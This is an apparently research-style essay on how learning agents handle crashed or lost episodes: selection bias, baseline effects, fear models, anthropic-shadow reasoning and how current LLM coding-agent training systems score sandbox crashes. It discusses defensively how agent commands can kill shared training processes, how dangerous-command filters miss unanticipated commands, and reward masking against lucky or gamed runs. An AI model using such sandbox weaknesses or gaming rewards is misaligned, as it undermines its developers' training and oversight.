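Learning doesn't reduce this risk unless the designer lowers the exploration rate. Other policies, including Branavan's, give each action a weight and choose it with a probability equal to its share of the total. Training can change the probability of shutdown under these policies by changing the weights of other actions. Suppose shutdown has a weight of 1 and the other commands have a combined weight of 199, so the probability of shutdown is again 0.005. If successes raise the weight of one useful command from 50 to 500, the probability of shutdown falls to about 0.0015, and the chance of 1,000 steps without a shutdown rises to 21%. But if the other commands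 do badly and their combined weight falls from 199 to 99, the probability of shutdown doubles from 0.005 to 0.01.

In this simplified example, the weight of shutdown stays at 1. Real updates may adjust it slightly, but only in response to the results of other commands. Shutdown can become rarer because better actions outcompete it, but never because of evidence about shutdown itself.

Even a steadily falling probability may not be enough. If the probability of shutdown at step $t$ is $p_t$, the chance of never shutting down is

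$$\prod_{t=1}^{\infty} (1 - p_t)$$

The chance that the program never shuts down is above zero only if the shutdown probabilities $p_t$, taken over all steps $t$, have a finite sum. With $p_t = 1/(200+t)$, the probability starts near 0.005 and keeps falling, but the chance of lasting $n$ steps is $200/(200+n)$, which is 17% at 1,000 steps and approaches zero as $n$ grows. With $p_t = 1/(13+t)^2$, the probability starts at about the same level but falls faster, and the program has a 93% chance of never shutting down.

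Training can also make a program more likely to take the action that ends its run. In Benson's account, the shutdown took three clicks: Start, Shut Down and confirm. Branavan and colleagues report an average of about 27 choices per action. A program choosing evenly among 27 options would make those three clicks in a row about once in 20,000 attempts, which could explain why the host shut down only on some nights. But some help articles include instructions to use the Run command, which is also in the Start menu. Once the program has learned to open that menu, it is two clicks from a shutdown and would make them by chance about once in 730 attempts.

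### What survives the crash

Whether a crash can teach the learner anything depends on which processes and records survive it.

If the panic happens inside a virtual machine and the training loop runs outside it, the crash is an ordinary terminal state. The loop waits for the next screen, times out after perhaps 30 seconds, records a reward of −1 and restores an earlier snapshot. The update then makes the fatal command less likely. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a similar setup in *Computer-Using Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* to test agents that follow tutorials, modern counterparts of Branavan's program. The researchers saved the virtual machine's state before trying each candidate action so that they could reset it afterwards.

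If the panic kills the process that holds the data, the lesson is lost even if someone restarts the training loop. Reverb, a system that stores agents' experience for later training, can lose data when its server fails. *Reverb* (2021) explains that periodic checkpoints, which copy the server's contents to disk, limit the loss. Data can also be lost on the agent's side, because the software that records new steps holds them in a local buffer before sending them to the server in chunks. If only the agent's machine panics, the server may keep everything except the last few steps, which include the fatal command.

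A restart from a checkpoint can repeat the crash. If the checkpoint also restores the random-number generator and the environment behaves identically, the program will choose the same command every time. With fresh random numbers, it faces the same probabilities as before. If the probability of a shutdown is 0.005 per step, a program that saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps would need about 150 attempts on average to reach the next one. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, it would need fewer than two, so an engineer might not notice the problem. The attempt that reaches the next checkpoint contains no shutdown, which makes the policy look safer than it is.

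Test systems can have the same problem. Scylla, a framework for experiments with coding agents, saves a checkpoint after each completed run. After an interruption, it skips completed runs and continues with the next pending one (*Taming Scylla*, 2026). A run that crashed the whole machine would still be pending, so Scylla would try it again.

If the command permanently damages the machine, for example by overwriting the firmware it needs to start, the agent may not get another attempt. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) studies agents that cannot return to their starting state. For these agents, finding a good policy is futile if they cause irreparable damage in the process.

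### Why a learned world model does not help by itself

An agent with a world model could in principle foresee a shutdown without having to try it. But a learned world model depends on the same records as the policy. A typical one learns from examples of an observation $o$, an action $a$ and the next observation $o'$, by adjusting its parameters $\phi$ to maximize

$$\sum_i \ln p_\phi(o'_i \mid o_i, a_i)$$

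A shutdown that leaves no next observation adds no term to this sum.

In *Computer-Using World Model*, Guan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict the next screenshot in Word, Excel and PowerPoint, so that agents could compare actions without risking damage to real documents. The predicted screenshots raised agents' task scores by up to 8%. Each of the 2,876 training examples consisted of a screenshot, an action and the screenshot that followed. All came from successful, continuous episodes, so none could have included an action that switched off the computer.

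Such a model always predicts a next screenshot, even for a shutdown, so it has to extrapolate from actions that look similar. Clicking a confirmation button usually closes a window and reveals whatever was behind it, so the model might predict an intact desktop.

Some world models also predict whether the episode will continue. *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) describes such a predictor in Dreamer, an algorithm that trains its policy on imagined episodes. Without one, according to *Maximum Entropy Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent may plan for rewards in states it can't reach because the episode has already ended. But the predictor needs recorded endings to learn from. If every shutdown is missing from the data, the agent may imagine collecting rewards after its machine has stopped. Adding a symbol for "no further observation" would let the model express the right prediction, but the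 data would still contain no example of when to use it.

A model can learn about shutdown from what people have written about it. Today's language models were trained on many help pages that explain what a Shut Down button does. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, tutorials raised one agent's success rate from 44.9% to 51.7%. Adding a second step, in which the model judged several candidate actions before choosing one, raised it to 57.4%. Also showing the model real screenshots of what each action would lead to made almost no further difference, with success rates between 57.5% and 58.0%. The model often failed to recognize progress or success in these screenshots. An agent that predicted a blank screen would likewise have to recognize it as a failure.

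### Black Hole reinforcement learning

*Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Black Holes* (Micali, 2022), a master's thesis at MIT, studies a learner in an environment where certain states are "black holes". If an episode enters one, the learner loses all the reward from that episode and all information about its steps. Statisticians call such data censored, because the learner still knows that it has lost an episode. If it didn't know that the episode had taken place, the data would be truncated.

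This loss is more severe than the one in *Q-learning with censored data* (2012), where the states and actions before the interruption survive. But a learner can still use a count of lost episodes. If one policy loses 40 episodes in 100 and another loses 5, the learner can take the difference into account without knowing which actions caused the losses. Evolution strategies, which compare whole policies by their total reward, could use such a count directly.

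Because a black hole wipes out the reward from the whole episode, the best action can depend on how much the agent has already earned. Suppose a command earns 2 points but has a 10% chance of leading to a black hole, and the episode ends afterwards. Using the command raises the expected total from 0 to 1.8 for an agent with no points but lowers it from 50 to 46.8 for an agent with 50, so only the first agent should use it. A policy based only on the agent's present location treats both cases the same way. Adding information to the state can solve this, but it also increases the number of states the learner has to handle. Micali proposes three models that make this trade-off differently.

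For two of the models, Micali gives a policy-gradient algorithm and proves a limit on how far its expected reward will fall short of the best possible after a finite amount of training. The guarantee requires that the agent has some chance of starting at each location in the environment. Micali also assumes that all episodes have the same fixed length.

Micali then drops the requirement about starting states and proves that a learner can still converge on an optimal policy if it knows the probability of each starting state. Knowing these probabilities might help the learner estimate how many episodes are missing. For example, if 200 of 1,000 episodes should start in a certain folder, but only 120 of the surviving records do, then about 80 of the episodes that started there entered a black hole. Micali leaves open the case in which the possible starting states are sparse and their probabilities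 are unknown.

Standard reinforcement learning theory assumes that something survives each loss, records it, and starts another episode with the learner intact. In Branavan's 2009 design, no process remained to record the loss when the host shut down. Unknown starting points were not the obstacle, because the program began each help article from a known state.

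## How do lost episodes bias what is learned?

If the training loop runs on a separate machine, it survives the panic and can start another episode, but it may still learn nothing from the one that crashed. An episode is lost if its outcome never reaches the update, either because the crash destroyed the record or because someone discarded it. Learning only from the remaining episodes introduces selection bias, because what happens in an episode affects whether it stays in the data.

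Suppose a program can repair a configuration file in two ways. Method A always earns 0.5. Method B earns 0.8 with probability 0.6, and otherwise it crashes the machine and leaves no record. After 100 attempts with each, the record contains 100 scores of 0.5 for A and about 60 scores of 0.8 for B. B's recorded average is 0.8, so it looks far better than A. But if a crash is worth 0, B's true value is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, slightly below A's.

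The records don't include the value of a crash, so the designer has to choose it. If a crash is worth $c$, B's value is $0.48 + 0.4c$, and B is the better choice only if $c$ is above 0.05. If a crash takes an hour of an engineer's time and the designer scores it at −5, B is worth −1.52.

In general, let $S$ be 1 if an episode survives and 0 if it is lost, and let $R$ be its reward. The records estimate $E[R \mid S=1]$, the expected reward given survival. The designer wants to know $E[SR + (1-S)c]$, which also counts the crashes. If episodes survive with probability $s$ and the survivors' mean reward is $m$, the records are too high by

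$$m - [\,s\,m + (1-s)\,c\,] = (1-s)(m-c)$$

The error is the crash rate multiplied by the gap between the average score of surviving episodes and the value of a crash. For method B it is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, and collecting more episodes does not reduce it. The bias usually favours risky actions, but it can go the other way. If a program runs out of memory only during long, careful solutions that would have scored well, careful work looks worse in the records than it is.

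### What a discarded crash earns

A policy-gradient loop using the basic update described earlier learns from each episode's reward minus the baseline $b$, rather than from a separate average for each action. An episode whose reward equals the baseline therefore adds nothing to the update, and neither does a missing episode. On average, discarding a crash has the same effect as recording it with a reward equal to the baseline.

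To derive this, let $g$ be the gradient of the log-probability of all the agent's choices in an episode. If a quantity $X$ depends on the policy's parameters only through those choices, then $E[X g] = \nabla E[X]$. Setting $X = S(R-b)$ gives

$$E[S(R-b)\,g] = \nabla E[S(R-b)] = \nabla E[SR + (1-S)\,b]$$

The last step adds the constant $b$ inside the expectation, which leaves the gradient unchanged. Averaging over survivors alone divides everything by the probability of survival. That makes the gradient step longer but doesn't change its direction.

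Different baselines therefore lead the same loop to different choices:

| Baseline | Implied value of A | Implied value of B | The loop favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.48 | A |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Neither |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.68 | B |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.80 | B |

With no baseline, the loop favors A, which is correct if a crash is worth 0, even though B's surviving scores average 0.8. This happens because the update depends on how often successes arrive as well as on their scores, and B's successes arrive only 60% as often as A's.

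A baseline of zero can make crashes more likely when crashed episodes are discarded. Suppose the reward is minus the number of minutes a task takes, so every finished episode has a negative score. A discarded crash then counts as 0, which is better than the score of any finished episode. The updates make every finished episode less likely, and some of the probability they remove goes to actions that crash the machine.

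Designers often use the average recent reward as the baseline. If lost episodes don't count towards that average, $b$ equals the survivors' mean $m$, and the update for the average survivor becomes

$$\frac{\nabla E[SR] - m\,\nabla E[S]}{E[S]} = \nabla E[R \mid S=1]$$

The loop then maximizes the average reward of surviving episodes, regardless of how many survive. In the example, it moves steadily from A to B. The recorded average rises from 0.5 to 0.8 during training, while the true average, with crashes counted as 0, falls from 0.5 to 0.48. If only one in a hundred B episodes survived, training would be slower but would still favour B. The recorded average would again approach 0.8, and the true average would fall to 0.008.

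The formula assumes a fixed baseline. If the loop recalculates the baseline after each batch of episodes, the implied score of a crash changes as the policy changes. Some loops also divide by the standard deviation of the rewards in the batch. The size of the update then depends on which episodes were recorded, so a crash has no single implied score. The formula also applies when a filter removes crashed runs on purpose. In either case, if the loop can detect that an episode is missing, the designer can avoid the problem by choosing a score to record for it.

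### Learners that avoid what they have not seen

When an action never appears in the data, whether the learner chooses it depends on the value the learner assumes for it. The Q-learning program returned to the fatal command because its initial values were high, but a learner that assumes the worst about unfamiliar actions would avoid it.

Pessimism of this kind is common in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of records and cannot try anything new. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) showed how strong its effect can be. The researchers trained agents on standard datasets after replacing the true rewards with zeros, random numbers or the negatives of the true rewards. One task was to make a simulated robot hop forward as fast as possible without falling. The resulting policies often beat both the policy that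 had collected the data and a policy trained to imitate the data. In some cases they also beat policies trained on the true rewards.

For example, in a small grid world, the agent should reach a key and avoid lava. In the data, attempts that touched the lava stopped early, while the others continued to the end of the episode. The learning algorithm subtracted a penalty proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ from the value of an action that appeared $n$ times, and it treated any record shorter than a full episode as having the lowest possible return. An agent could stay at the key indefinitely, so attempts that reached it counted as the longest. All three false rewards produced the same policy, which went to the key, while the imitating agent failed.

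Li and colleagues proved that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves a constrained problem, even if its designer never wrote down a constraint:

$$\max_\pi V^\pi_{\tilde r} \quad \text{subject to} \quad V^\pi_{c} \le 0$$

Here $V^\pi_{\tilde r}$ is the value of policy $\pi$ under the possibly false reward in the data. The cost $c$ is 1 for any state-action pair that the data distribution never produces and 0 otherwise. The agent therefore tries to stay in situations that the data covers, now and later. Li and colleagues call this tendency a "survival instinct". Imitating the actions in the data doesn't guarantee that the agent stays in covered situations, because a familiar action can still lead to a state where every recorded episode ends.

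The hopping robot's episodes ended when it fell, so longer episodes tended to have higher scores, which gave the records a useful bias. When training with false rewards, the researchers also removed the transitions marked as endings, so a fall looked like a record that broke off. In another task, where every episode lasted 1,000 steps, agents trained on false rewards generally did no better than imitation. False rewards also worked less well on data from a varied mix of policies, because an agent could stay within that data in many ways, some of them poor.

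In a further experiment, the team deleted every step that had incurred a safety cost and ran ordinary pessimistic algorithms on the remaining data. These performed about as well as the best specialized safety algorithms, which had used all the data, although one group of tasks remained difficult. Deleting failures can therefore make a pessimistic learner safer, even though it misleads a policy-gradient loop with a positive baseline. The theory requires that some safe policy stays entirely within the remaining data. Li and colleagues also warn that if the data favours behaviour the user doesn't want, even the correct reward may fail to produce the right policy.

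Pessimism about missing actions does little to stop the learner from choosing method B, because B appears in the data. With 60 surviving records for B and 100 for A, a penalty of $k/\sqrt{n}$ lowers B's estimate to $0.8 - 0.129k$ and A's to $0.5 - 0.1k$. The learner chooses A only if $k$ is greater than about 10, or about 100 with a hundred times as much data. Keeping the steps before each crash would help more, because the grid-world algorithm would give those 40 broken records the lowest possible return, which would lower B's estimate.

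### Disasters that fade from the data

Even a crash that the loop records can disappear from the data later. A deep Q-network, which does Q-learning with a neural network instead of a table, usually trains on samples from a replay buffer, a store of recent steps. Once the policy learns to avoid a disaster, it stops producing new examples of it, and the old ones eventually drop out of the buffer. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, showed that the policy can then drift back towards the disaster.

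They demonstrated this with a game called Adventure Seeker. A player stands on a slope and moves left or right by about a hundredth of the slope's width each turn. The reward is the player's height, but a player who goes past the top falls off and the episode ends. The best policy is to climb to a certain point and move back whenever the player passes it. The network quickly learned a good policy, but with further training it switched to always moving right, and the player started falling off again.

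A table would not have this problem, because each entry stays the same until the agent visits that situation again. A neural network uses the same parameters for many situations, so training on safe parts of the slope also changes its estimates near the edge. A larger penalty for falling doesn't solve this, since the penalty leaves the buffer along with the record of the fall. Keeping every record only delays the problem. If 50 falls occur in the first 10,000 steps, they make up one step in 200, but after another million safe steps they make up only about one in 20,000.

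The remedy of Lipton and colleagues uses a second network, which they call a fear model. It estimates the probability $F(s)$ that state $s$ will lead to a catastrophe within a set number of steps. After each catastrophe, the program adds the preceding states to a permanent store of dangerous examples. It trains the fear model on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states, however rare catastrophes have become. The main network then learns towards a lower target:

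$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - \lambda F(s')$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In Adventure Seeker, every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. Simply replaying catastrophes more often did not improve on the ordinary network.

The warning has to come early enough for the agent to act on it. In a task of balancing a pole on a cart, some agents whose fear models covered only the last five steps kept failing because by then they could no longer save the pole, so the researchers extended the warning to 20 steps. Results on Atari games were mixed. In Seaquest, the fear model raised the score but left the number of deaths about the same.

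The penalty could also make an agent too cautious. Lipton and colleagues proved a limit on how much reward this can lose when rewards are between 0 and 1. If the best policy spends at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its time in dangerous states, using an accurate fear model reduces the average reward per step by at most $\lambda\varepsilon$. With Adventure Seeker's penalty of $\lambda = 40$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the loss is at most 0.04.

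The problem doesn't depend on the design details of deep Q-networks, which are now old. Many policy-gradient loops discard their episodes after each update, so they keep even fewer records of past disasters. The fear model still needs someone or something to identify a catastrophe afterwards. For a kernel panic, the loop could use a log on another machine. If the log ends without a closing entry, the loop can treat the last few states in it as dangerous.

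A more recent method does not require the agent to experience a disaster itself. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) gave an agent a few short image sequences showing dangerous behaviour. A neural network with an external memory stores these sequences and compares them with the agent's last few observations as it moves. The agent receives a penalty that grows with the similarity. The researchers used sequences rather than single images because an agent penalised for seeing any car might avoid all cars, when it only needs to avoid walking in front of one.

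Sanchez and colleagues tested the agent in a simulated street scene, where it saw only part of its surroundings and death ended the episode without feedback. The agent learned to avoid the fatal states and completed the task. Changing the threshold for the fear response produced a range of behaviour that they compare to anxiety disorders in people. The agent trusted its examples completely, so misleading ones could presumably teach it to avoid something harmless. Someone must also already know what the danger looks like, which raises again the problem of listing every command that can stop a machine.

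### When an observer ends the episode

Sometimes the agent's behaviour causes a person to stop it, and no single action is to blame. For example, a passenger may put up with one sharp turn in a self-driving car but take over after several. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, modelled this in 2022. Each action has a hidden cost, and the probability of termination at step $h$ depends on the total so far:

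$$p_h = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_h - d)}}$$

The constant $d$ sets the observer's initial patience. If $d$ is 4 and each sharp turn reduces that patience by 1, the probability of termination at each step is about 2% at the start, 12% after two sharp turns and 50% after four. A stopped agent receives no reward for the rest of the episode, but the learner keeps the record of that episode.

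The learner can estimate the hidden costs from these records by choosing the costs that best explain when the observer did and did not intervene. Steps without an intervention are also informative, so the learner gets evidence at every step instead of once per episode. Tennenholtz and colleagues proved that the error in the estimated cost of an action in a given state shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of times the agent has tried that action in that state.

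The agent then includes its estimated total cost in its description of the state and multiplies future rewards by its chance of still being active. This chance gives the discount rate $\gamma$ a physical meaning. If a machine has a 0.005 probability of shutting down at each step and later rewards are otherwise worth as much as earlier ones, the right discount rate is 0.995. In a driving game with simulated and human observers, the method earned more reward than policies given a fixed penalty for being stopped. It also did better than policies that could remember the whole episode but didn't estimate the costs.

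The method depends on keeping the terminated episodes. Without them, the data would contain only steps at which the observer didn't intervene. The best explanation would be that every action had the lowest cost the model allowed, so the learner would conclude that nothing it did could annoy the passenger.

### Can an agent correct for its own missing crashes?

An agent that reads its own log is in a similar position, because the log cannot contain a crash that ended the agent for good. This might seem to be a reason for the agent to ignore its record of survival, or at least to assume that the danger is greater than the record suggests. Philosophers and scientists have debated whether humanity should do the same, since its history cannot include a disaster that killed everyone.

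Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argued that such histories lie in a "shadow" that hides them from any observer, and that risk estimates based on the past are too low as a result. Suppose a supervolcano erupts in a given period with probability $P$, and humanity survives an eruption with probability $Q$. Among histories in which humanity survives the period, the proportion with an eruption is

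$$\frac{PQ}{1 - P + PQ}$$

With $P = 0.5$ and $Q = 0.1$, the probability estimated from survivors' histories is 1/11, and the true probability is 5.5 times that. The ratio grows without limit as $Q$ approaches 0. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that historical estimates deserve no confidence for events that would certainly cause extinction. They suggested comparing the Earth's record with evidence from elsewhere, such as craters on other bodies in the solar system.

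Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but argues that it answers the wrong question. The figure of 1/11 is the frequency that survivors should expect to find if they already know that $P$ is 0.5. Real observers know the frequency and want to estimate $P$. If there have been $k$ eruptions in $n$ periods and none was fatal, the probability of that record is

$$\binom{n}{k} P^k (1-P)^{n-k}\, Q^k$$

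The factor $Q^k$ does not depend on $P$, so it does not affect which value of $P$ fits best. The best fit is $k/n$, the observed frequency, as it is for a coin. For example, two eruptions in 22 periods are about 5,000 times more probable if $P$ is 1/11 than if it is 1/2. In a world with frequent, deadly eruptions, survivors would find misleadingly few eruptions in their past, but hardly anyone would survive long enough to be misled. Thomas argues that these two effects cancel out. *Anthropic Shadow* itself extends the example to a series of disasters, and its formula for the probability of a record separates the frequency of disasters from their deadliness in the same way.

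Thomas tests the intuition that one's own survival is special by imagining an observer on Mars who could have watched humanity die out. She and a person on Earth read the same geological record, and she can clearly treat a long period without extinction as evidence of safety. Their evidence differs only in that she knows "I am on Mars" and the person on Earth knows "I am on Earth", and Thomas sees no reason why this should affect an estimate of volcanic activity.

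The conclusion depends on a disputed principle about probability. Thomas holds that in ordinary situations people should match their expectations to known chances and disregard what they would have believed before knowing which person they were. Someone who starts without knowing which person they are may treat the number of people in each possible world as evidence, and can reach a different answer. Some of these views also treat one's own existence as evidence.

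If Thomas is right, an agent that has run once for 1,000 steps can learn from its unbroken log. A machine with a 0.005 probability of shutdown per step would last that long only 0.7% of the time, so the log is about 150 times more likely if the machine never shuts down. The agent should use this evidence even though it couldn't have read a log of its own destruction.

A log that omits fatal episodes can only make a potentially fatal action look safer. Suppose an agent initially considers every survival probability for method B equally likely. After ten successful uses, it will estimate the probability at 11/12, or about 92%. If the true figure is 60%, only about 0.6% of agents will survive ten uses, and all of them will be too confident. The others will have crashed and learned nothing. An agent that was too optimistic about B before its first attempt will never find evidence in its log for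 stopping.

Survival can still affect a sensible agent's plans when the danger may grow over time. For example, an agent might suspect that each command leaks a little memory and makes a crash more likely. If it is still running after 500 commands, that is evidence against a leak, so it can reasonably continue for longer than an agent that ignores this evidence.

How the log came to exist also matters. Thomas describes a researcher who seeks out ten centenarians with the same diet. Their long lives are little evidence for the diet, because the researcher would probably have found some centenarians even if it were unhealthy. If the researcher had chosen ten young people at random and all had reached 100, that would be strong evidence. A training loop that collects only surviving logs resembles the first case. Unless it also counts the episodes it started, its data can't show whether survival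 was normal or rare.

A single agent can end up in the same position if it restarts from a checkpoint and each restart also restores its log to its earlier state. The log will then contain only the attempt that succeeded, but a clock on another machine will show how long all the attempts took in total.

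## How do current training systems treat crashed runs?

The systems developers built in 2025 and 2026 to train language models to use computers mostly keep their records on machines the model cannot crash. Such a model might issue a hundred commands to fix a bug, and any of them could break the machine that runs them. Developers therefore divide the work among three groups of machines. *Belayer* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) calls them the rollout cluster, which runs the model; the environment cluster, which carries out its commands; and the training cluster, which updates the model.

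The commands run in sandboxes, which are isolated, disposable computers. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which each attempt at a coding task gets its own small virtual machine with its own kernel. The model writes a command, and a program outside the sandbox sends it over a network connection to a small server inside. The server runs the command and returns the output, which the outside program adds to the record. At the end, the task's tests run in the same sandbox and give a score of 1 or 0. The system then destroys the sandbox.

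If a command causes a kernel panic, only the sandbox halts. The model and the record of the run survive, including the command that caused the panic, as they would with any training loop that runs outside the machine it controls. Only the next observation and the test results are missing, and the trainer can still assign the run a score.

### Enforcing the interface

David Krueger's short online post *False assumptions and leaky abstractions in machine learning and AI safety* attributes the problems of embedded agency to a leaky abstraction, a simplified description whose hidden details sometimes matter. For example, a program can treat a file on a network drive like any other file until the connection fails. In Krueger's view, the notion of an agent in reinforcement learning is leaky in the same way.

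Krueger points out that machine learning relies on many assumptions that researchers know are false, and that it often works anyway because researchers enforce them. For example, the theory may assume that all examples are drawn independently from one source. Real data rarely meet this assumption, but researchers can make it approximately true by fixing a dataset and drawing the training and test examples from it at random. He argues that safety researchers should study how to enforce such assumptions and should also build settings where they can fail, because nobody fully understands what happens when they do.

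A sandbox enforces the agent-environment interface. The text it returns is supposed to be the only way anything inside it can affect the model, which is the condition Lewandowski and colleagues gave for treating an embedded agent as an ordinary one. How well a sandbox meets this condition depends on its engineering.

NVIDIA's *SWE-RL (Stages 2.1–2.2)*, part of the instructions for training its Nemotron 3 Super model, describes a weaker separation. On many shared research clusters, users lack the administrator rights that stronger isolation requires, so the sandboxes are containers that have their own files but share the host's kernel and memory. A kernel panic in such a container would halt the whole host, and a command such as "pkill", which stops processes by name, could end the training processes or the model's server on the same machine. NVIDIA adds a watchdog that kills sandbox processes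 when they use too much memory, and a filter that blocks certain dangerous commands. Like Branavan's one-line fix, the filter stops only the commands that someone anticipated.

An agent's actions can also disrupt the system running it when no single command is at fault. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) describes training a coding agent with 512 containers running at once for each round of attempts. With several experiments running in parallel, thousands of containers overloaded Docker, the software that managed them, and eventually crashed it. The developers fixed this by spreading the containers over a pool of machines. Standard reinforcement learning has no way to represent the combined load that an agent's attempts place on the system running them.

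### What score does a crash receive?

Once the record is safe, the developer has to choose what to do with it. Many of these systems let the model attempt each task several times and use the group's average score as the baseline. Suppose three of eight attempts pass the tests, three fail them and two crash the sandbox. The table shows each attempt's score minus the baseline, which determines how the update changes the probability of the model's actions.

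| Treatment of crashes | Each pass | Each failed test | Each crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove them from the group | +0.5 | −0.5 | No update |
| Score them 0 | +0.625 | −0.375 | −0.375 |
| Score them −1 | +0.875 | −0.125 | −1.125 |

If a crash scores 0, the same as a failed test, training does not discourage a model from crashing on tasks it would probably fail anyway. Suppose a cautious method passes 10% of the time and never crashes, while a risky command passes 30% of the time and crashes the machine 40% of the time. Training then favours the risky command, which is sensible if the machine is disposable but not if someone needs it. If a crash scores −1 and a pass scores 1, the risky command averages −0.1 and the cautious method 0.1, so training favours caution.

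The model also learns nothing from a crash that happens every time, because each score is compared with the group average. If all eight attempts crash, each score equals the average, whether a crash scores 0, −1 or −100. Chang and colleagues discard groups in which every attempt passes or every attempt fails. Before training, they also remove tasks that the current model never solves. A task whose obvious first step always crashes the sandbox would therefore probably be removed before the model could learn from it.

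DeepSWE masks any run that reaches the limit on text or steps, or that takes more than 20 minutes, so the run has no direct effect on the policy. The main purpose is to withhold undeserved rewards. For example, an agent may fix a bug by luck in its first ten steps and then edit files at random until it runs out of steps. The tests would still pass, so a reward would encourage the aimless editing as well as the fix. In a comparison using a smaller model, masking prevented or delayed a collapse in reward during training.

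DeepSWE gives a score of 0 if the agent's code fails any of the final tests or takes more than five minutes to run them. The agent can therefore learn from writing code that freezes the tests, but it may receive no feedback if it freezes its sandbox while working.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, started from DeepSWE's training framework but chose the opposite rule for overlong runs. A model that reaches 100 turns or its text limit without submitting an answer scores 0. After training, the smaller of their two models solved more tasks and averaged 7.0 turns per task, down from 23.7. The zero scores may have taught it to take fewer unnecessary turns, although other parts of the training could also explain the change. The rule has no separate provision for crashes. If a dead sandbox returned errors until the model ran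 out of turns, the run would score 0, and the model could learn to avoid the command that caused the crash.

Chang and colleagues' system records whether each run ended because the model finished, used up its budget, ran out of space for text or hit an error. During coding training, it labels runs "aborted" if the sandbox failed to start, the connection dropped or the tests timed out. It removes these runs from their group before calculating the average, as in the first row of the table. This is meant to keep faults unrelated to the model from distorting the baseline. But the derivation for discarded episodes showed that removing a crash has the same effect, on average, as giving it a score equal to the baseline, so a model that caused the crash learns nothing from the command responsible.

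When training the model to search the web, Chang and colleagues used the same recipe but gave a reward of −0.1 to any run that used up its budget without a final answer. The method would allow a similar penalty for a crash if the developer knew that the model had caused it.

### Repairing the sandbox or restoring it

Developers can also try to prevent failures that aren't the model's fault. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (KwaiKAT Team, 2026) describes training runs that improved slowly or collapsed. The team first suspected the learning algorithm and spent considerable effort adjusting it. They then audited a sample of early runs and found that about 16% contained at least one failure caused by the sandbox.

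Two kinds of fault were especially common. The machines hosting the sandboxes stored so many large system images that their disks were about 95% full at peak times. They deleted files almost continuously to make room, which slowed the sandboxes and caused 6–7% of all runs to time out. Incorrect system settings made some tests give the wrong result in another 6–7% of samples, so a correct solution could be scored as a failure, or an incorrect one as a success. In the most severe cases, one fault left the model with empty observations for about 40 steps.

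After repairs, each of these two problems affected fewer than 1% of runs, the overall rate of sandbox errors fell below 2%, and training collapses became about a tenth as common. The repairs also make a crash stronger evidence that the model caused it, though they don't directly teach the model anything about crashes. Suppose the model causes 1% of runs to time out. If the sandbox causes another 6.5%, the model is responsible for only about 13% of timeouts, so a penalty would mostly fall on runs where the model wasn't at fault. Once the sandbox causes less than 1%, the model is responsible for more than half.

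Belayer restores a failed sandbox instead of restarting the run. To measure the damage from rare faults, Zhou and colleagues injected faults with a probability of 0.5% into an existing training system. These affected about 9% of runs because each run had many steps. Restarting is slow, since the median run took 461 seconds. They also found that failures in 1% of the sandbox's actions could make this phase of training 49% longer.

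Belayer saves the sandbox's files, running processes and memory, and links this copy to the text in the model's context at that point. It tries to do this while the model is generating its next response, when the sandbox would otherwise be idle. After a failure, it restores both the copy and the text, and the model continues from there. The two have to match because, if the system restored only the text, the model might continue as if it had installed a package that was no longer there. Recovery was 1.5 to 3.5 times faster than with the comparison method.

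Returning a run to an earlier point after a crash works well for a hardware fault but can hide a crash that the model caused. Suppose the model chooses a fatal command 20% of the time and each of two harmless commands 40% of the time. After each crash, Belayer returns the model to the point before the command, and the model chooses again. The finished run contains one of the two harmless commands, with equal probability, and can earn full reward because it has no record of the fatal one. A developer could avoid this by saving the abandoned attempt as a separate run with its own score.

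### Whose fault was the crash?

All of these choices depend on knowing what caused a failure, which the symptoms often don't reveal. A connection may drop because a network switch failed or because the model shut down the sandbox's network. A machine may run out of memory because its host is overloaded or because the model started too many programs at once. Tests may time out because the disk is slow or because the model's code contains an endless loop. Chang and colleagues treat test timeouts as unrelated to the model and discard those runs, while DeepSWE scores them 0.

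A system that discards unexplained crashes will therefore discard some that the model caused. None of these reports gives a figure for how often this happens. The KwaiKAT Team attributes its 16% to the sandbox but doesn't describe how the auditors reached that conclusion.

Some evidence about what caused a crash is already available, since the model cannot have broken a sandbox that never started. Chang and colleagues' system automatically repeats a command only if it can prove that the first attempt never began, because running some commands twice would do harm. The same check could help separate faults that occurred before a command started from those that came after.

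A developer could also restore a snapshot from just before the crash and run the command again on a different host. Suppose sandbox faults would disrupt 1% of replays, while a fatal command would crash every one. A second crash is then 100 times more likely if the command caused the first one. One repeated crash would raise the probability that the model caused the failure from the 13% in the earlier example to about 94%. Replaying would work less well for crashes that depend on timing or on how busy the host is.

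A model working inside the sandbox also has to tell whether an error comes from its task or from the environment. In one of Zhou and colleagues' tests, an injected fault caused an out-of-memory error while the model was trying to fix a bug. The model treated the error as part of its task and changed its approach, so it never exposed the real bug. The KwaiKAT Team deliberately adds missing packages, brief command failures and cut-off output to its training environments so that the model learns to keep diagnosing the problem when they occur. Such training can teach a model to handle faults that don't end the run, but it doesn't teach the model which of its own commands would stop the machine.

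### What a model can learn from text

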